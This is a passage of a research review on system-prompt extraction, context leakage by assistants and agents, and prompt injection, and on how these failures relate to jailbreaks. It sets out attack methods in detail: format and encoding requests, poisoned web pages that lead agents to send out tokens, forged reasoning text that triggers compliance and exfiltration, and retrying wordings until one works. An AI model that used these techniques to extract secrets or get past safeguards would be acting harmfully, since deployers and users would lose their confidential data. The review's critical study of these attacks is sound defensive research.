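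Failure-First tried to count such cases. Of 801 compliant responses with visible reasoning, 274 (34.2%) followed a trace containing some language of concern. The project searched for keywords ranging from "must refuse" to "caution", and a model can write "caution" without judging a request harmful. Models complied in 43.9% of the cases where the search found language of concern. In a later analysis of 4,886 traces, Failure-First put the figure at 19.5%, then lowered it to about 12.5% after another model confirmed only 64% of a sample of 50. The two analyses covered different sets of traces, which may explain some of the drop.

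Failure-First also concluded that larger models notice harm more often than small ones but override their concerns at about the same rate, between 27% and 35%. These percentages include cases that the project classed as neither compliance nor refusal, which its own definition of the rate excludes. Without those cases, the project's counts give a rate of 62% for the smallest models and 47%, 32% and 44% for successively larger groups. The rate therefore looks far from constant, though the samples are too small and mixed to show a trend.

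In the later analysis, about two-thirds of the traces where a model expressed concern and then complied gave the required format as the justification. The reasoning was, in effect, that the model's job was to fill in the structure and not to judge the content. If those traces are accurate, the model detected the harm and the task gave it a reason to continue. Failure-First says it has not established a causal mechanism.

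#### Whether the traces give the real reason

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested whether reasoning traces affect refusals. They had four open models write five traces for each of 1,946 prompts, then five answers from each trace. Answers that followed the same trace agreed with each other much more than answers to the same prompt did overall. The trace therefore influences the outcome, and isn't just an account of a decision the model has already made.

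The trace sometimes influenced the decision without giving a reason for or against helping. For one prompt about identity theft, Yamaguchi and colleagues fixed only the first sentence of the trace. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 almost always complied when that sentence presented the question as something the model was trying to work out, but refused every time when it said that someone was asking the model the question. The researchers had chosen prompts whose outcome depended heavily on the trace, so this sensitivity may be unusual. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the decision formed more gradually.

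A trace can also be wrong about what the model will do next. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) describes a model that planned to avoid harmful content and then wrote encouragement to self-harm. An automated judge rated the trace safe and the answer harmful.

When a model writes in its reasoning that it is complying because of the required format, that explanation is therefore worth testing. Researchers could delete the sentence about the format, let the model continue from there, and see whether it refuses more often. If it doesn't, the sentence was probably not the reason it complied.

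### Refusals to reveal secrets

Maskey, Zhao, Chua, Epifantsev and their colleagues all measured refusals of harmful requests but not refusals to reveal secrets, so they didn't test whether the two kinds of refusal share an internal mechanism.

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found that, across 20 open models, strong jailbreaks were more likely to work on a second model if the two models represented harmless prompts in similar ways. They argue that jailbreaks exploit flaws in how models represent text in general, as well as gaps in safety training. Such flaws might also affect confidentiality, but the study tested whether attacks on one model worked on another and judged only answers to harmful requests.

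Protecting secrets and refusing harmful requests could share part of their mechanism. A supplier's price of £84 is harmless, so a signal for harmfulness should not help protect it, and the model would have to recognise the secret some other way. The last step, declining to answer, could still depend on the same refusal direction. To find out, researchers could calculate that direction from harmful requests alone, remove it, and ask the garden furniture shop's assistant for a price it had previously withheld. If the assistant then gave the price, the two behaviours would have at least that last step in common.

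## Experiments that ask for confidential text as a formatting or summarising job

In some confidentiality experiments, an attacker disguises a request for hidden text as a formatting job. In others there is no attacker, and a model doing ordinary office work includes a private fact in a summary or an email.

### Copying from the context

Zhang and colleagues, who devised the sentence-by-sentence and 90% tests for a stolen system prompt, made an early systematic measurement of prompt theft in 2023. They gave 11 models hidden prompts from three public collections and sent up to 105 requests for each prompt, based on a handful of plain requests to repeat earlier text. By the 90% test, they recovered 86.0% of the prompts from GPT-4 and 95.2% from the largest Llama 2 model, although both models receive markers that separate the developer's text from the user's. Many of the hidden prompts were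 ordinary instructions, such as to write a haiku, so these figures mainly measure how readily the models repeated their context and are weaker evidence of how well a model protects text it has been told to keep secret.

Zhang and colleagues asked commercial assistants for the output in another language, then translated it back. They did this partly to get past software that might scan answers for the English text of the prompt, so their success doesn't show that calling the job a translation weakened the model's own refusals.

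Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RepeatLeakage*, linked such leaks to how accurately models copy. They argue that a model repeating a text relies on its context rather than on knowledge from training. To test this, they gave three small open models factual statements to complete or repeat, and added random noise to the models' representation of one noun. On one set of facts, the noise lowered the probability that Llama 3 8B gave to the correct completion from 92% to 40%, but lowered the probability it gave to the correct repetition only from 75% to 69%.

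This test is weaker than it looks because Peng and colleagues scored a repetition by its first word alone and never added noise to that word. A model can copy the first word of a sentence without using a noun that comes later, so the noise would have had little effect on the score however the model repeats text. Their conclusion is probably still right, since a model can copy a random password that was never in its training data.

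When Qwen2-7B was asked to repeat questions, it gave the correct first word a probability of only 53%, which rose to 71% once noise had garbled the question. This resembles instruction/data confusion, and Peng and colleagues suspect that the model could not tell whether to repeat the question or answer it.

They then tried to extract 90 system prompts that had leaked from custom versions of ChatGPT. A single request produced a nearly complete copy 69% to 78% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 2% to 14% for requests taken from Zhang and colleagues. The new request specified which text to repeat, asked for the original format and instructed the model to start its reply with a compliant opening. If Qi and colleagues are right about how refusals work, the opening could have mattered most, but nobody tested the three parts separately.

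Weak models also pose a greater risk to secrets than to content safety, because leaking a secret only requires copying text. A small model can reproduce a password it has been given even if it doesn't know how to make a nerve agent.

### Thirteen formats for the same system prompt

Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026), in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, came much closer to testing the effect of a format. They wrote 80 system prompts for assistants in fields such as finance and healthcare, each containing sensitive information such as an access key or an internal policy. They kept the 46 that every model had protected when asked directly. They then asked seven models for the system prompt in 13 formats, changing only the name of the format in one short request.

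Their attack success rate for each model and format is the share of system prompts that the model disclosed fully or partly, with one attempt per prompt. The set includes only prompts that the models had already protected, so the rate is meant to count only leaks caused by the format.

The table shows the average rate within each of the paper's four classes of format, calculated from its figures for individual formats.

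| Model | Structured notations | Logs and system files | Altered spelling or characters | Symbols, such as Morse code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70% | 49% | 21% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77% | 39% | 22% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54% | 35% | 11% | 5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 81% | 60% | 34% | 17% |
| Mistral Small | 70% | 64% | 34% | 14% |
| Phi-3.5 MoE | 70% | 65% | 51% | 10% |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 54% | 34% | 21% | 0% |

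The order of the classes is the same for all seven models, which is the most convincing part of the study. Sahu and colleagues attribute this to task framing, in which a model treats a request for a structured version as a harmless conversion job, even if it would refuse to reveal the same text.

Their summary overstates the size of the effect. They say that structured formats often succeeded more than 90% of the time, but only three of the 91 combinations of model and format did, all with GPT-4.1 mini. They also report rates of up to 97.8% for whole classes of formats and call them averages, but for four of the models these rates are too high to be averages. The rates probably count a prompt as leaked if any format in the class extracted it. That is a reasonable estimate of what a persistent attacker could get, but it measures success over several attempts rather than one.

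Leak rates also varied widely within each class of format. GPT-4.1 mini leaked 24% of the prompts when asked for JSON and more than 90% when asked for either of the other two structured notations. Among the formats based on logs and system files, its rates ranged from 13% to 91%. Machine-readable structure can't be the whole explanation, because JSON is as structured as the two notations that produced far more leaks.

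### A baseline of zero

Sahu and colleagues compare these rates with a 0% success rate for direct requests. But they had already discarded the 34 prompts that failed the direct test, so the rate for the remaining prompts had to be zero. Some of the remaining prompts may have passed by luck and would leak if someone asked again.

As a rough calculation, suppose each of the seven models had the same 7.6% chance of leaking any given prompt when asked directly once. The chance that none of them leaked it would be about 57.5% (0.924 to the seventh power), which is enough to reduce 80 prompts to 46. If the researchers repeated the direct question, the remaining prompts would then leak about 7.6% of the time. This could explain much of the 10% average for symbols, but not the 68% average for structured notations. Asking for Morse code may therefore work hardly any better than asking directly.

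The correction could be larger for some models. The percentages for Mistral Small, Phi-3.5 and Granite fit totals of 29, 30 and 34 prompts, not 46, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Its text also names a different version of Mistral Small from the one in its tables.

Besides the format, the experiment may also have changed what the user was asking for. In places, Sahu and colleagues describe the direct question as a request for the system prompt. But in their account of how they established the baseline, the direct questions asked for the protected facts, such as a confidential variable, while the later requests asked for the whole system prompt in a given format.

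In the garden furniture shop, this is the difference between asking what the bench cost the shop and asking for all the assistant's instructions in a table. A model could refuse the first request but comply with the second because only the first names the secret. A request for all the instructions with no format specified might have worked just as well, but the experiment didn't test one, so it's unknown how much of the 68% was due to the format.

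### What the judge counted

The judge was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. It received the system prompt, the attacker's request and the response, and had to answer either "leakage" or "no leakage". Leakage included exact quotations, fragments, paraphrases, encoded text and anything else that might help someone reconstruct the system prompt. People checked a random sample of the judge's decisions, but the paper does not report how often they agreed with it.

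Under this rule, a table containing the shop's returns policy and advice on tone would count as leakage even if the model had left out the supplier's price. That table would also be a breach under OpenAI's Model Spec. However, the paper's example prompt marks only a key as confidential, so a model that left out the key and reformatted the rest would be counted as a failure even though it had followed that instruction.

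The loose rule also makes the comparison with the baseline less fair. A question about a key gives a model little reason to describe its role or other rules, while a request for the whole prompt covers both. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't distinguish partial from complete disclosure. Since they had planted identifiable keys in some prompts, they could have searched the responses for those keys and separately reported how often they appeared.

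The judge could also have made the opposite error and missed leaks in the obscure encodings. Before the attacks, the researchers checked with harmless text that each model could produce each format. But a model that can write a short phrase in Morse code may garble a whole system prompt, and a judge may fail to recognise a garbled copy. Some of the low rates for symbols may therefore be due to the model or the judge handling the encoding poorly rather than to better protection.

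### Wording and newer models

Small changes in wording also affected the results. Sahu and colleagues found that adding one word to the name of one format consistently raised its success rate, and that two requests with the same meaning often had different outcomes. They give no figures for this. If wording matters that much, a single request per format is a weak basis for comparing formats, and averaging over several wordings would have been safer. The researchers also found that rewording the system prompt changed the rates, and they propose such rewording as a defence.

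The study deliberately left out models that reason at length before they answer, and it included none of the leading models of 2026. Other recent work suggests that newer models still leak, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the format. *Just Ask* (2026) describes an automated attacker that extracted system prompts from all 41 models it tried. Simple techniques were enough for 86% of the successes, and only the leading closed models required more sophisticated ones. Some search assistants refused direct requests but described their own workings when the attacker avoided phrases such as "system prompt". *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (November 2026) also used an automated attacker and reported leaks from eight in ten models.

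A model can also leak a secret in its reasoning. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025) tested models that were supposed to release a text only to users with a password. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never revealed protected information in its answers to users without the password, but the reasoning summaries that Google provides to developers often contained the password. An application that displays those summaries would leak the password even though the model had correctly refused.

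### Meeting notes with a secret in them

A model that refused to reveal its instructions in any form would block all of these attacks, but refusing doesn't help when the request is legitimate and only one fact in the source is private. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) studied this problem with ConfAIde, a set of privacy tests based on contextual integrity. This theory holds that whether a disclosure is acceptable depends on who passes what information to whom, and in what setting. For example, a patient's diagnosis may go to a doctor but not to an advertiser.

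In the most realistic test, three people at a meeting discuss a secret about a fourth person, such as a health problem or a surprise party, and agree that the person mustn't find out. They also mention something everyone needs to know, such as a deadline. The fourth person then joins the meeting with one other colleague. The model receives the full transcript and must write either a summary for everyone who attended or a list of action items for the fourth person. Mireshghallah and colleagues used 20 transcripts and ran each task ten times.

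| Model | Task | Included the secret | Left out the public information | Made either mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Summary | 39% | 10% | 42% |
| GPT-4 | Action items | 29% | 76% | 89% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Summary | 57% | 27% | 74% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Action items | 38% | 89% | 96% |

Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that the action items leaked less because the request named the person who wasn't supposed to know. The lists also left out far more of the public information, so they may have leaked less because they included less of everything. The researchers searched for secrets as exact strings, which would miss paraphrased secrets, so the true leak rates may be higher.

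GPT-4 included the secret in at least one of ten summaries for 80% of the transcripts. If the risk had been 39% per summary for every transcript, that figure would have been about 99%, so GPT-4 must have been much less likely to reveal the secret for some transcripts than for others.

The paper says that the models received instructions to preserve privacy, but the summary prompt in its appendix contains no explicit instruction to do so. The transcript did make clear that the fourth person should not know. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't help. GPT-4's rate of leaking in summaries went from 39% to 40%, and the model left out the public information more often.

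A simpler ConfAIde test shows that a model can recognise a privacy rule and still break it. One character has confided in a second, who then talks to a third. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether the second character could pass the secret on, it wrongly said yes in only 4% of cases. When they asked it to write what that character should say, in 93% of the scenarios it revealed the secret at least once in ten attempts. In 51% of the failures where the researchers read its reasoning, ChatGPT acknowledged that privacy mattered and then disclosed the secret. In another 38%, it assumed that the third character already knew.

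### The same problem in newer models

Later models do much better on the meeting summaries. In *Social World Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) reran that test on 200 examples and counted a summary as acceptable if it included the key details and left out the secret. The share of acceptable summaries was 57.5% for GPT-4o, 91.0% for o3, 98.0% for o1 and 99.5% for GPT-4.1. The original transcripts date from 2023, so the benchmark could have been in newer models' training data.

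The ability to withhold confidential information doesn't carry over well to more complicated work. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 125 simulated workplace tasks, such as searching emails and chats and then writing to a colleague or an outside partner. Each task normally involved four facts that the recipient needed and four that the recipient shouldn't have. GPT-4.1 disclosed at least one of the private facts in 25.9% of the tasks and GPT-5 in 27.8%. Across nine models, the rate ranged from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9% for Grok-3. DeepSeek-R1 also passed on only 53% of the facts the recipient needed, so its low disclosure rate is weak evidence of discretion.

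CI-Work is harder partly because the agent has more facts to sort and often has to infer from people's roles which ones are private. In one failure, the agent revealed the lowest price a company would accept in a negotiation.

Fu, Qin and colleagues also changed the instructions to GPT-5. When the user stressed that the task was important and asked for a thorough, concrete answer, the agent disclosed private facts substantially more often, which suggests that an innocent request for completeness can produce leaks. When the user also pointed the agent to relevant sources without first removing the sensitive ones, the share of tasks with a disclosure nearly doubled. This result is less clear, because the added instruction directed the agent towards the private material. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort reduced leaks only slightly, and the larger versions of GPT-4.1 leaked more than the smaller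 ones, partly because the smaller ones overlooked details in long documents.

Leak rates are higher in the most recent measurements. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 combinations of model and agent software on 936 tasks involving email, calendars, documents and other applications. The share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, GPT-6 Astra had to send a manager an update on job applicants and included an applicant's criminal record from a background check.

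Guo and colleagues kept a task only if it had already made another agent, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, leak something. This selection raised the leak rates, whereas Sahu and colleagues' selection lowered the baseline to zero. The figures compare agents on tasks known to cause leaks, but they don't measure how often agents leak in ordinary office work.

Guo and colleagues also worded the tasks to encourage leaks without asking for anything private. They used ten patterns drawn from earlier leaks, such as asking for a self-contained document, the exact wording of the source, or a template that others can reuse. These closely resemble the summarising and formatting requests in the studies of harmful content. The researchers also had a plain version of each task, which would have allowed a matched comparison, but they reported results only for the reworded tasks.

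The agents protected information better when it looked sensitive. On average, they leaked 17.1% of credit card details and 29.4% of US social security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. A supplier's price looks more like a booking detail than a credit card number, so agents may protect it less well.

### Why these leaks are not bypassed refusals

A request can bypass a refusal only if the model would have refused the same thing when asked more directly. The meeting test makes a reasonable request for a summary and never asks for the secret, so refusing would be a mistake. The model should write a summary that omits the secret, but this might begin with the same words as a summary that reveals it. Safety training that mainly affects the first few words of an answer would therefore not prevent the leak, and neither would restoring the model's ability to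 refuse.

The model errs in choosing what to include. It has learned to write complete summaries, so it includes the secret because it was an important part of the meeting. This could be a form of competing objectives, between completeness and discretion, but the conflict is over whether to include a single sentence, not whether to do the task.

Confusing instructions with data doesn't explain it either. The request to keep the secret is part of the transcript, so the model shouldn't treat it as a command. But if the model ignored the request entirely, it would tell the fourth person the secret. It has to use the request as evidence of who is allowed to know what.

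A model can leak a secret even when the secret appears nowhere in its answer. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, gave eight commercial models a secret number and told them to protect it. The models refused all 160 direct requests. The researchers then gave them harmless, unrelated tasks and trained a separate program to guess the number from the responses. The program exactly recovered 82% of four-digit numbers from Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 0.01% for random guessing.

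The proposed explanation is that models avoid the digits they are supposed to protect, so an attacker can infer the number from the digits that are missing. Against Claude Opus 4.6, the share of digits guessed correctly rose from about 5% with a short confidentiality instruction to 64% with a long one. The attacker must know which model is in use and how long the secret is. For two of the eight models, guesses were no better than chance on numbers of four or more digits.

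*Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) found something similar in stories by models that had a secret word and instructions not to reveal it. A guesser choosing between two words identified Claude Opus 4.6's secret word 78.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When the instructions told the model to avoid all associations with the word, the guesser was right 25.0% of the time, so reversing its guesses would have made it right 75% of the time. With GPT-5.4, the guesser did no better than chance under either instruction, but it was right only 8.8% of the time under the second, so reversing its guesses would have made it right 91.2% of the time.

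### The resemblance to content safety

Structured formats work better than obscure encodings against both confidentiality and content safety protections, which is the clearest parallel between the two. In Sahu and colleagues' study, structured notations extracted something from 68% of the system prompts on average, and symbols from 10%. In the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, structured wrappers were one of the two most successful kinds of attack on content safety. Bin Safi found that models often failed to refuse harmful requests in unusual scripts but rarely gave a harmful answer.

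The same weakness could explain both patterns. A model that treats a request for structured output as routine work might not check whether it should supply the contents, whatever they are. Mismatched generalisation fits the results less well, because it predicts more leaks in notations that are rare in training, and Sahu and colleagues found more in familiar ones.

But the same order could come from how well models handle each format, without any shared weakness in their protections. Models have seen many configuration files and very little Morse code, so they are better at producing structured text, whether its content is harmful or confidential. An obscure encoding may get past a refusal and still produce unusable text. The studies also used different models, requests and definitions of success, so they can't show whether the models most vulnerable to producing harmful text in a given format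 were also the most vulnerable to revealing confidential text in it.

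## Tests of whether the same cause is at work

Researchers can test whether a framing defeats a protection by removing the protection. If the framing works by getting past a confidentiality rule, a plain request should work about as well as the framed one once the rule is removed. Rahman and Kim ran this test on an agent that held a secret while it read a hostile web page. They did not test harmful content, so the comparison with content safety has to come from other studies.

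### A secret and a hostile web page

The agent's job was to summarise a web page. Its context contained a made-up access token and a rule against showing the token to the user or sending it anywhere except one trusted address. The agent could finish or make a web request, which a mock tool recorded without sending. The attacker controlled only the text of the page. The token counted as leaked if it appeared in the agent's reply or in a request to any address except the trusted one.

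A leak counted as a success only if it happened with a poisoned page and not with a clean one, so an agent that leaked its token whatever it read would score zero. This design shows that the poisoned page caused the leak, but not which words on the page did. To find that out, Rahman and Kim compared pages with the same goal but different wording.

The first tests used ten kinds of attack, most of which asked for the token fairly openly, hid the instruction or applied social pressure. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, leaked the token in none of 200 trials. GPT-4o mini leaked it in 10% of trials, always under the same kind of attack, and Llama 3.1 8B leaked it in 19.5%.

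Rahman and Kim then wrote eight more pages. One was a plain version for comparison, and the other seven presented the leak as a routine step.

| Pages | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Plain version | 0% | 0% |
| Five that made the secret part of a routine request | 0%, 0%, 10%, 100%, 100% | 0%, 50%, 65%, 85%, 100% |
| Two that made the attacker's address look trustworthy | 40%, 70% | 100%, 100% |
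| All eight together | 40.0% | 62.5% |

The two pages with a misleading address could have worked without changing how the agent interpreted its task, because an agent that mistook the address for the trusted one would still have been trying to follow the rule. Excluding those pages makes little difference for GPT-4o, which leaked 42% of the time on the other five. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also failed on different pages. One page succeeded every time against GPT-4o but never against GPT-4o mini.

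These figures make the contrast between open and routine wording look clearer than it is. The one early attack that worked on GPT-4o mini, with a 100% success rate, already presented the leak as a matter of where to send data. Rahman and Kim say the later pages expand on that attack, but don't explain why the plain version among them scored 0% on the same model.

### Removing the rule

Rahman and Kim then ran both sets of attacks on GPT-4o with and without the confidentiality rule.

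| Attacks on GPT-4o | With the rule | Without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The ten original kinds | 0% | 0% |
| The eight later pages | 31.9% | 38.1% |

They conclude that there was little refusal to bypass. They think GPT-4o followed the instructions on the page because those instructions looked like part of its task, which is instruction/data confusion.

The small change in the bottom row is weaker support for this than it looks, because removing the rule would also have made no difference to the routine wordings if they had bypassed it completely. The top row is more informative. If the rule had been stopping the original attacks, some of them should have worked once it was removed. None did, so something else must have stopped them.

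Training could explain the result. Deleting a rule from the prompt doesn't remove any resistance to hidden instructions that the model learned in training, and the routine wordings may have got past that resistance. This would still involve confusion between instructions and data, but the model would be ignoring instructions because it recognises them as attacks, rather than because they came from a web page, so it would obey any attack it failed to recognise.

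The experiment is also too small to rule out a modest effect of the rule. GPT-4o leaked in 51 of 160 trials with the rule and in about 61 of 160 without it. Treating the trials as independent, a rough 95% interval for the reduction in the leak rate is −4 to 17 percentage points. In a separate run with the rule, GPT-4o leaked in 64 of 160 trials. Rahman and Kim describe the gap between the two identical runs with the rule as about 13 points, but it is 13 trials, or about 8 points. That is still larger than the difference of about 6 points between the trials with and without the rule.

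The result also depends on what the rule said. When Rahman and Kim used a broader rule that forbade passing on the token in any form, GPT-4o stopped leaking it on these pages. The ablation (an experiment that removes one component) therefore shows that one short rule did little. A better rule might have given the wordings something to bypass.

Rahman and Kim ran the ablation only on GPT-4o. With the rule in place, the later pages worked better than the original attacks on five of the six models. The exception was Mistral 7B, which leaked in 26.0% of trials on the original attacks and 27.5% on the later pages. They suggest that the gap disappears in a model that rarely refuses anyway. But Gemma 2 9B leaked almost as often on the original attacks (22.0%) and far more often on the later pages (86.2%), so Mistral's high starting rate can't be the whole reason.

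A single model's leak rate depends on the surrounding software. Llama 3.1 8B leaked in 62.5% of trials on the later pages in one setup and 21.2% in another.

A larger limitation for the garden furniture shop is that the attack came through a web page, which GPT-4o had reason to distrust with or without a rule. The shop's assistant is supposed to help customers, so without a rule it would probably tell a customer who asked what the bench cost. The rule would then be the assistant's main reason to refuse, and a request for a table might well succeed by getting round it.

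### A plausible reason is not enough

In Wu and colleagues' study of programming jobs, models were more likely to write harmful data when the job gave them a legitimate reason to. A simple version of that idea would be that a model discloses whatever it is protecting if the request makes doing so seem appropriate. Rahman and Kim similarly predicted that a page would succeed if it asked for the token in a role that such a value would naturally fill.

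To test the prediction, the researchers wrote thirteen new pages, each with a different pretext, and ran each one ten times on GPT-4o. None of the 130 trials produced a leak. One page was not quite a fair test because it asked for a value computed from the token, but the other 120 trials also produced no leaks. The researchers recorded what the agent did on the other twelve pages and found that it never made a web request. Because the pretexts failed to get the agent to act, the trials did not test what it would include in a request.

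The next test used a page that had worked and changed only the name it gave the secret and the short reason for including it. The original page succeeded in all ten trials. Versions that called the secret a credential failed in all 20, and versions that called it an arbitrary identifier succeeded in 10 of 40. Some of these identifiers had scored zero on the new pages, so the rest of the original page must have contributed a good deal.

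The credential result is the strongest evidence against the simple account. The token was a credential, and web requests often carry credentials, so calling it one should have been the most natural reason to include it. Instead, the word "credential" seems to have made GPT-4o less likely to include it. The attacker's use of that word had much more effect than a confidentiality rule in the system prompt.

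This caution may be specific to GPT-4o. An earlier page that presented the token as a login value scored 0% on GPT-4o but 85% on GPT-4o mini. The credential test also used only two names and 20 trials, so its result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 16%.

### Trying several wordings

A page's success rate can fall sharply when the page is rewritten. Rahman and Kim rewrote each of the two most successful pages in five ways and ran every version ten times. Both originals had succeeded in all 20 of their trials against GPT-4o. The rewritten versions averaged 52% for one page and 14% for the other.

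An attacker can try one wording after another until something works. For the page whose versions averaged 52%, Rahman and Kim calculate that the chance of at least one success is 52% with one wording, 82% with two and 96% with three. These figures fit five wordings with success rates of 100%, 100%, 60%, 0% and 0%. If $p_i$ is the success rate of wording *i*, the chance of success with *k* different wordings chosen at random is

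$$P_k = 1 - \frac{1}{\binom{5}{k}}\sum_{|S|=k}\ \prod_{i \in S}(1-p_i)$$

where the sum runs over every set *S* of *k* wordings. With two wordings there are ten possible pairs. Seven of them include a wording that always works, so they can't fail. Two pairs combine the 60% wording with a useless one and fail 40% of the time, and the last pair consists of the two useless wordings and always fails. The average chance of failure is (0.4 + 0.4 + 1)/10, or 18%. With three wordings, only one of the ten possible sets lacks a wording that always works, and it fails 40% of the time, which gives an average of 4%.

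Independent attempts with a 52% chance each would do worse.

| Attempts | A different wording each time | Independent attempts at 52% | One wording, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| 2 | 82% | 77% | 57% |
| 3 | 96% | 89% | 59% |

An attacker who never repeats a wording does better because each failure rules out a wording that was probably bad. After one failure, the chance that the next wording works rises from 52% to 62.5%, whereas with independent attempts it stays at 52%. Repeating a single wording helps least because a wording that doesn't work will keep failing.

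The 96% figure applies only to the better of the two pages. The published average and spread for the other page are consistent with one wording that works 70% of the time and four that never work. An attacker who tried three different wordings would then succeed only 42% of the time. Both calculations assume that the attacker starts with a page known to work, and the thirteen new pretexts show how hard it can be to write one by hand.

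### Who the text seems to come from

Rahman and Kim inferred confusion between instructions and data from models' behaviour, while Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for it inside the models. Special markers normally indicate which text came from the system prompt, the user, a tool or the model's own earlier reasoning. The researchers placed the same passages of web text inside each kind of marker and trained a classifier to identify the marker from the model's activations. Because the passages were the same for every marker, the classifier could learn only the markers' effect on the activations.

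They then applied the classifier to a conversation placed entirely inside the user's markers. Text in the style of the model's own reasoning still registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85%. In four open models, text that sounded like a user registered as the user's 76% to 88% of the time, even inside the markers for tool output. The models evidently relied far more on how the text sounded than on the markers.

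Ye and colleagues exploited this by adding text that imitated a model's reasoning. They tested six OpenAI models on 313 harmful requests. The models complied with at most 4% of such requests when asked directly or through standard jailbreaks. With the forged reasoning, the three GPT-5 models complied with 17% to 52%, and the other three with more than 80%.

The researchers also hid forged reasoning in a web page, then asked an agent that could access a file of secrets to summarise the page. An ordinary hidden instruction made the agent send out the file in 0% to 2% of trials with most models, and in 26% with the weakest. Forged reasoning raised the rate to 56% to 70% for every model.

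This is the strongest evidence for a shared cause, because one technique defeated both protections and the researchers measured the confusion behind it. For harmful content, the success rate was 9% in the attempts where the classifier detected the least confusion before the model wrote anything, and 90% in those where it detected the most. In a separate test on secrets, which used 1,000 ordinary hidden instructions and no forged reasoning, the rate rose similarly, from 2% to 70%.

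These two trends are based on different measurements. The researchers measured whether the forged text registered as the model's reasoning for harmful content, and whether the command registered as coming from the user for secrets. Half of the harmful-content attempts were versions rewritten in a different style, so part of that trend may reflect some other effect of the rewriting. The trend for secrets is easier to interpret because the researchers kept the command the same and varied the text around it in 212 ways.

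The two protections also differed in strength. The GPT-5 models resisted the requests for harmful content much better than the other models did, but every model leaked the file in at least 56% of trials. Whatever made the GPT-5 models safer with harmful requests seems to have done little to stop them from leaking secrets.

Ye and colleagues also found that absurd forged reasons for complying succeeded almost as often as plausible ones (60% versus 63%). When they kept the argument but removed the style of the model's reasoning, success fell from 61% to 10%. For this attack, the apparent source of the text mattered much more than whether it offered a legitimate reason.

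Role confusion explains less when a customer openly asks for a table, because the customer isn't imitating anybody and the model correctly treats the request as the user's. It may still play a part, because Ye and colleagues found that text registers less strongly as part of the system prompt the later it appears in the context, whatever its markers. A confidentiality rule near the end of a long system prompt might therefore have less influence on the model, even when the request is an ordinary one.

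### The same technique against both targets

In April 2025, HiddenLayer, a company that sells security software for AI systems, reported an attack that combined role-play with requests made to look like policy documents. McCauley, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs*, list 21 models that produced harmful content, three of them only after minor adjustments. They say a modified version of the attack also extracted the system prompts of many leading models.

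The company gives no success rates, so one lucky attempt and a reliable attack would look the same in its list. It also changed the request between the two targets and combined several tricks, so readers cannot tell whether the same element was responsible both times. The company has a commercial interest in concluding that models need outside protection.

One result in the report points away from a shared cause. Advanced reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, produced harmful content after minor adjustments, but the version of the technique for extracting system prompts did not work on them. McCauley and colleagues give only "certain intricacies" as the reason.

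A public contest provides better numbers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports on a competition that Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran in March and April 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute as a sponsor. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts to make 22 models break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) gives these average success rates:

| Target | Direct attack in chat | Instructions hidden in outside text |
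|---|---|---|
| Confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Prohibited actions | 4.2% | 36.8% |

Hiding the instructions multiplied the success rate by 3.8 for confidential information, by 3.3 for prohibited content, and by almost nine for prohibited actions. A shared weakness to hidden instructions could explain why the first two factors are similar. But the similarity could also be a coincidence, because participants chose their own attacks and the scenarios differed between targets.

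Some attacks in the contest worked on many scenarios with only small changes. One template succeeded in 58% of the scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. The results don't show how many of those successes exposed secrets and how many produced harmful content. Participants also discovered forged reasoning on their own, and it was among the most common strategies.

Newer models still share weaknesses of this kind. Gray Swan AI's *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a later contest with 13 models, in which hidden instructions succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families.

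### Training for one protection and testing the other

If the same weakness causes both failures, training that corrects it for secrets should also make a model safer with harmful requests. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank instructions by their source. The model learned to ignore or refuse user messages that conflicted with the system prompt. The training included requests to reveal the system prompt, but deliberately left out jailbreaks and attempts to steal passwords.

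The new model was 63% better at resisting theft of its system prompt than a similarly trained model that had not seen these examples, and over 30% better at resisting jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned the ranking as a general principle.

Their jailbreak tests don't fit that explanation well. They placed the jailbreaks in the system message, which ranks highest in their scheme, so learning only to put the system message first would not make a model resist them. The training may instead have made the model more likely to refuse, and the new model did refuse more harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks. The two protections could still share a general tendency to refuse, but that would be little evidence that the model had learned whose instructions to follow.

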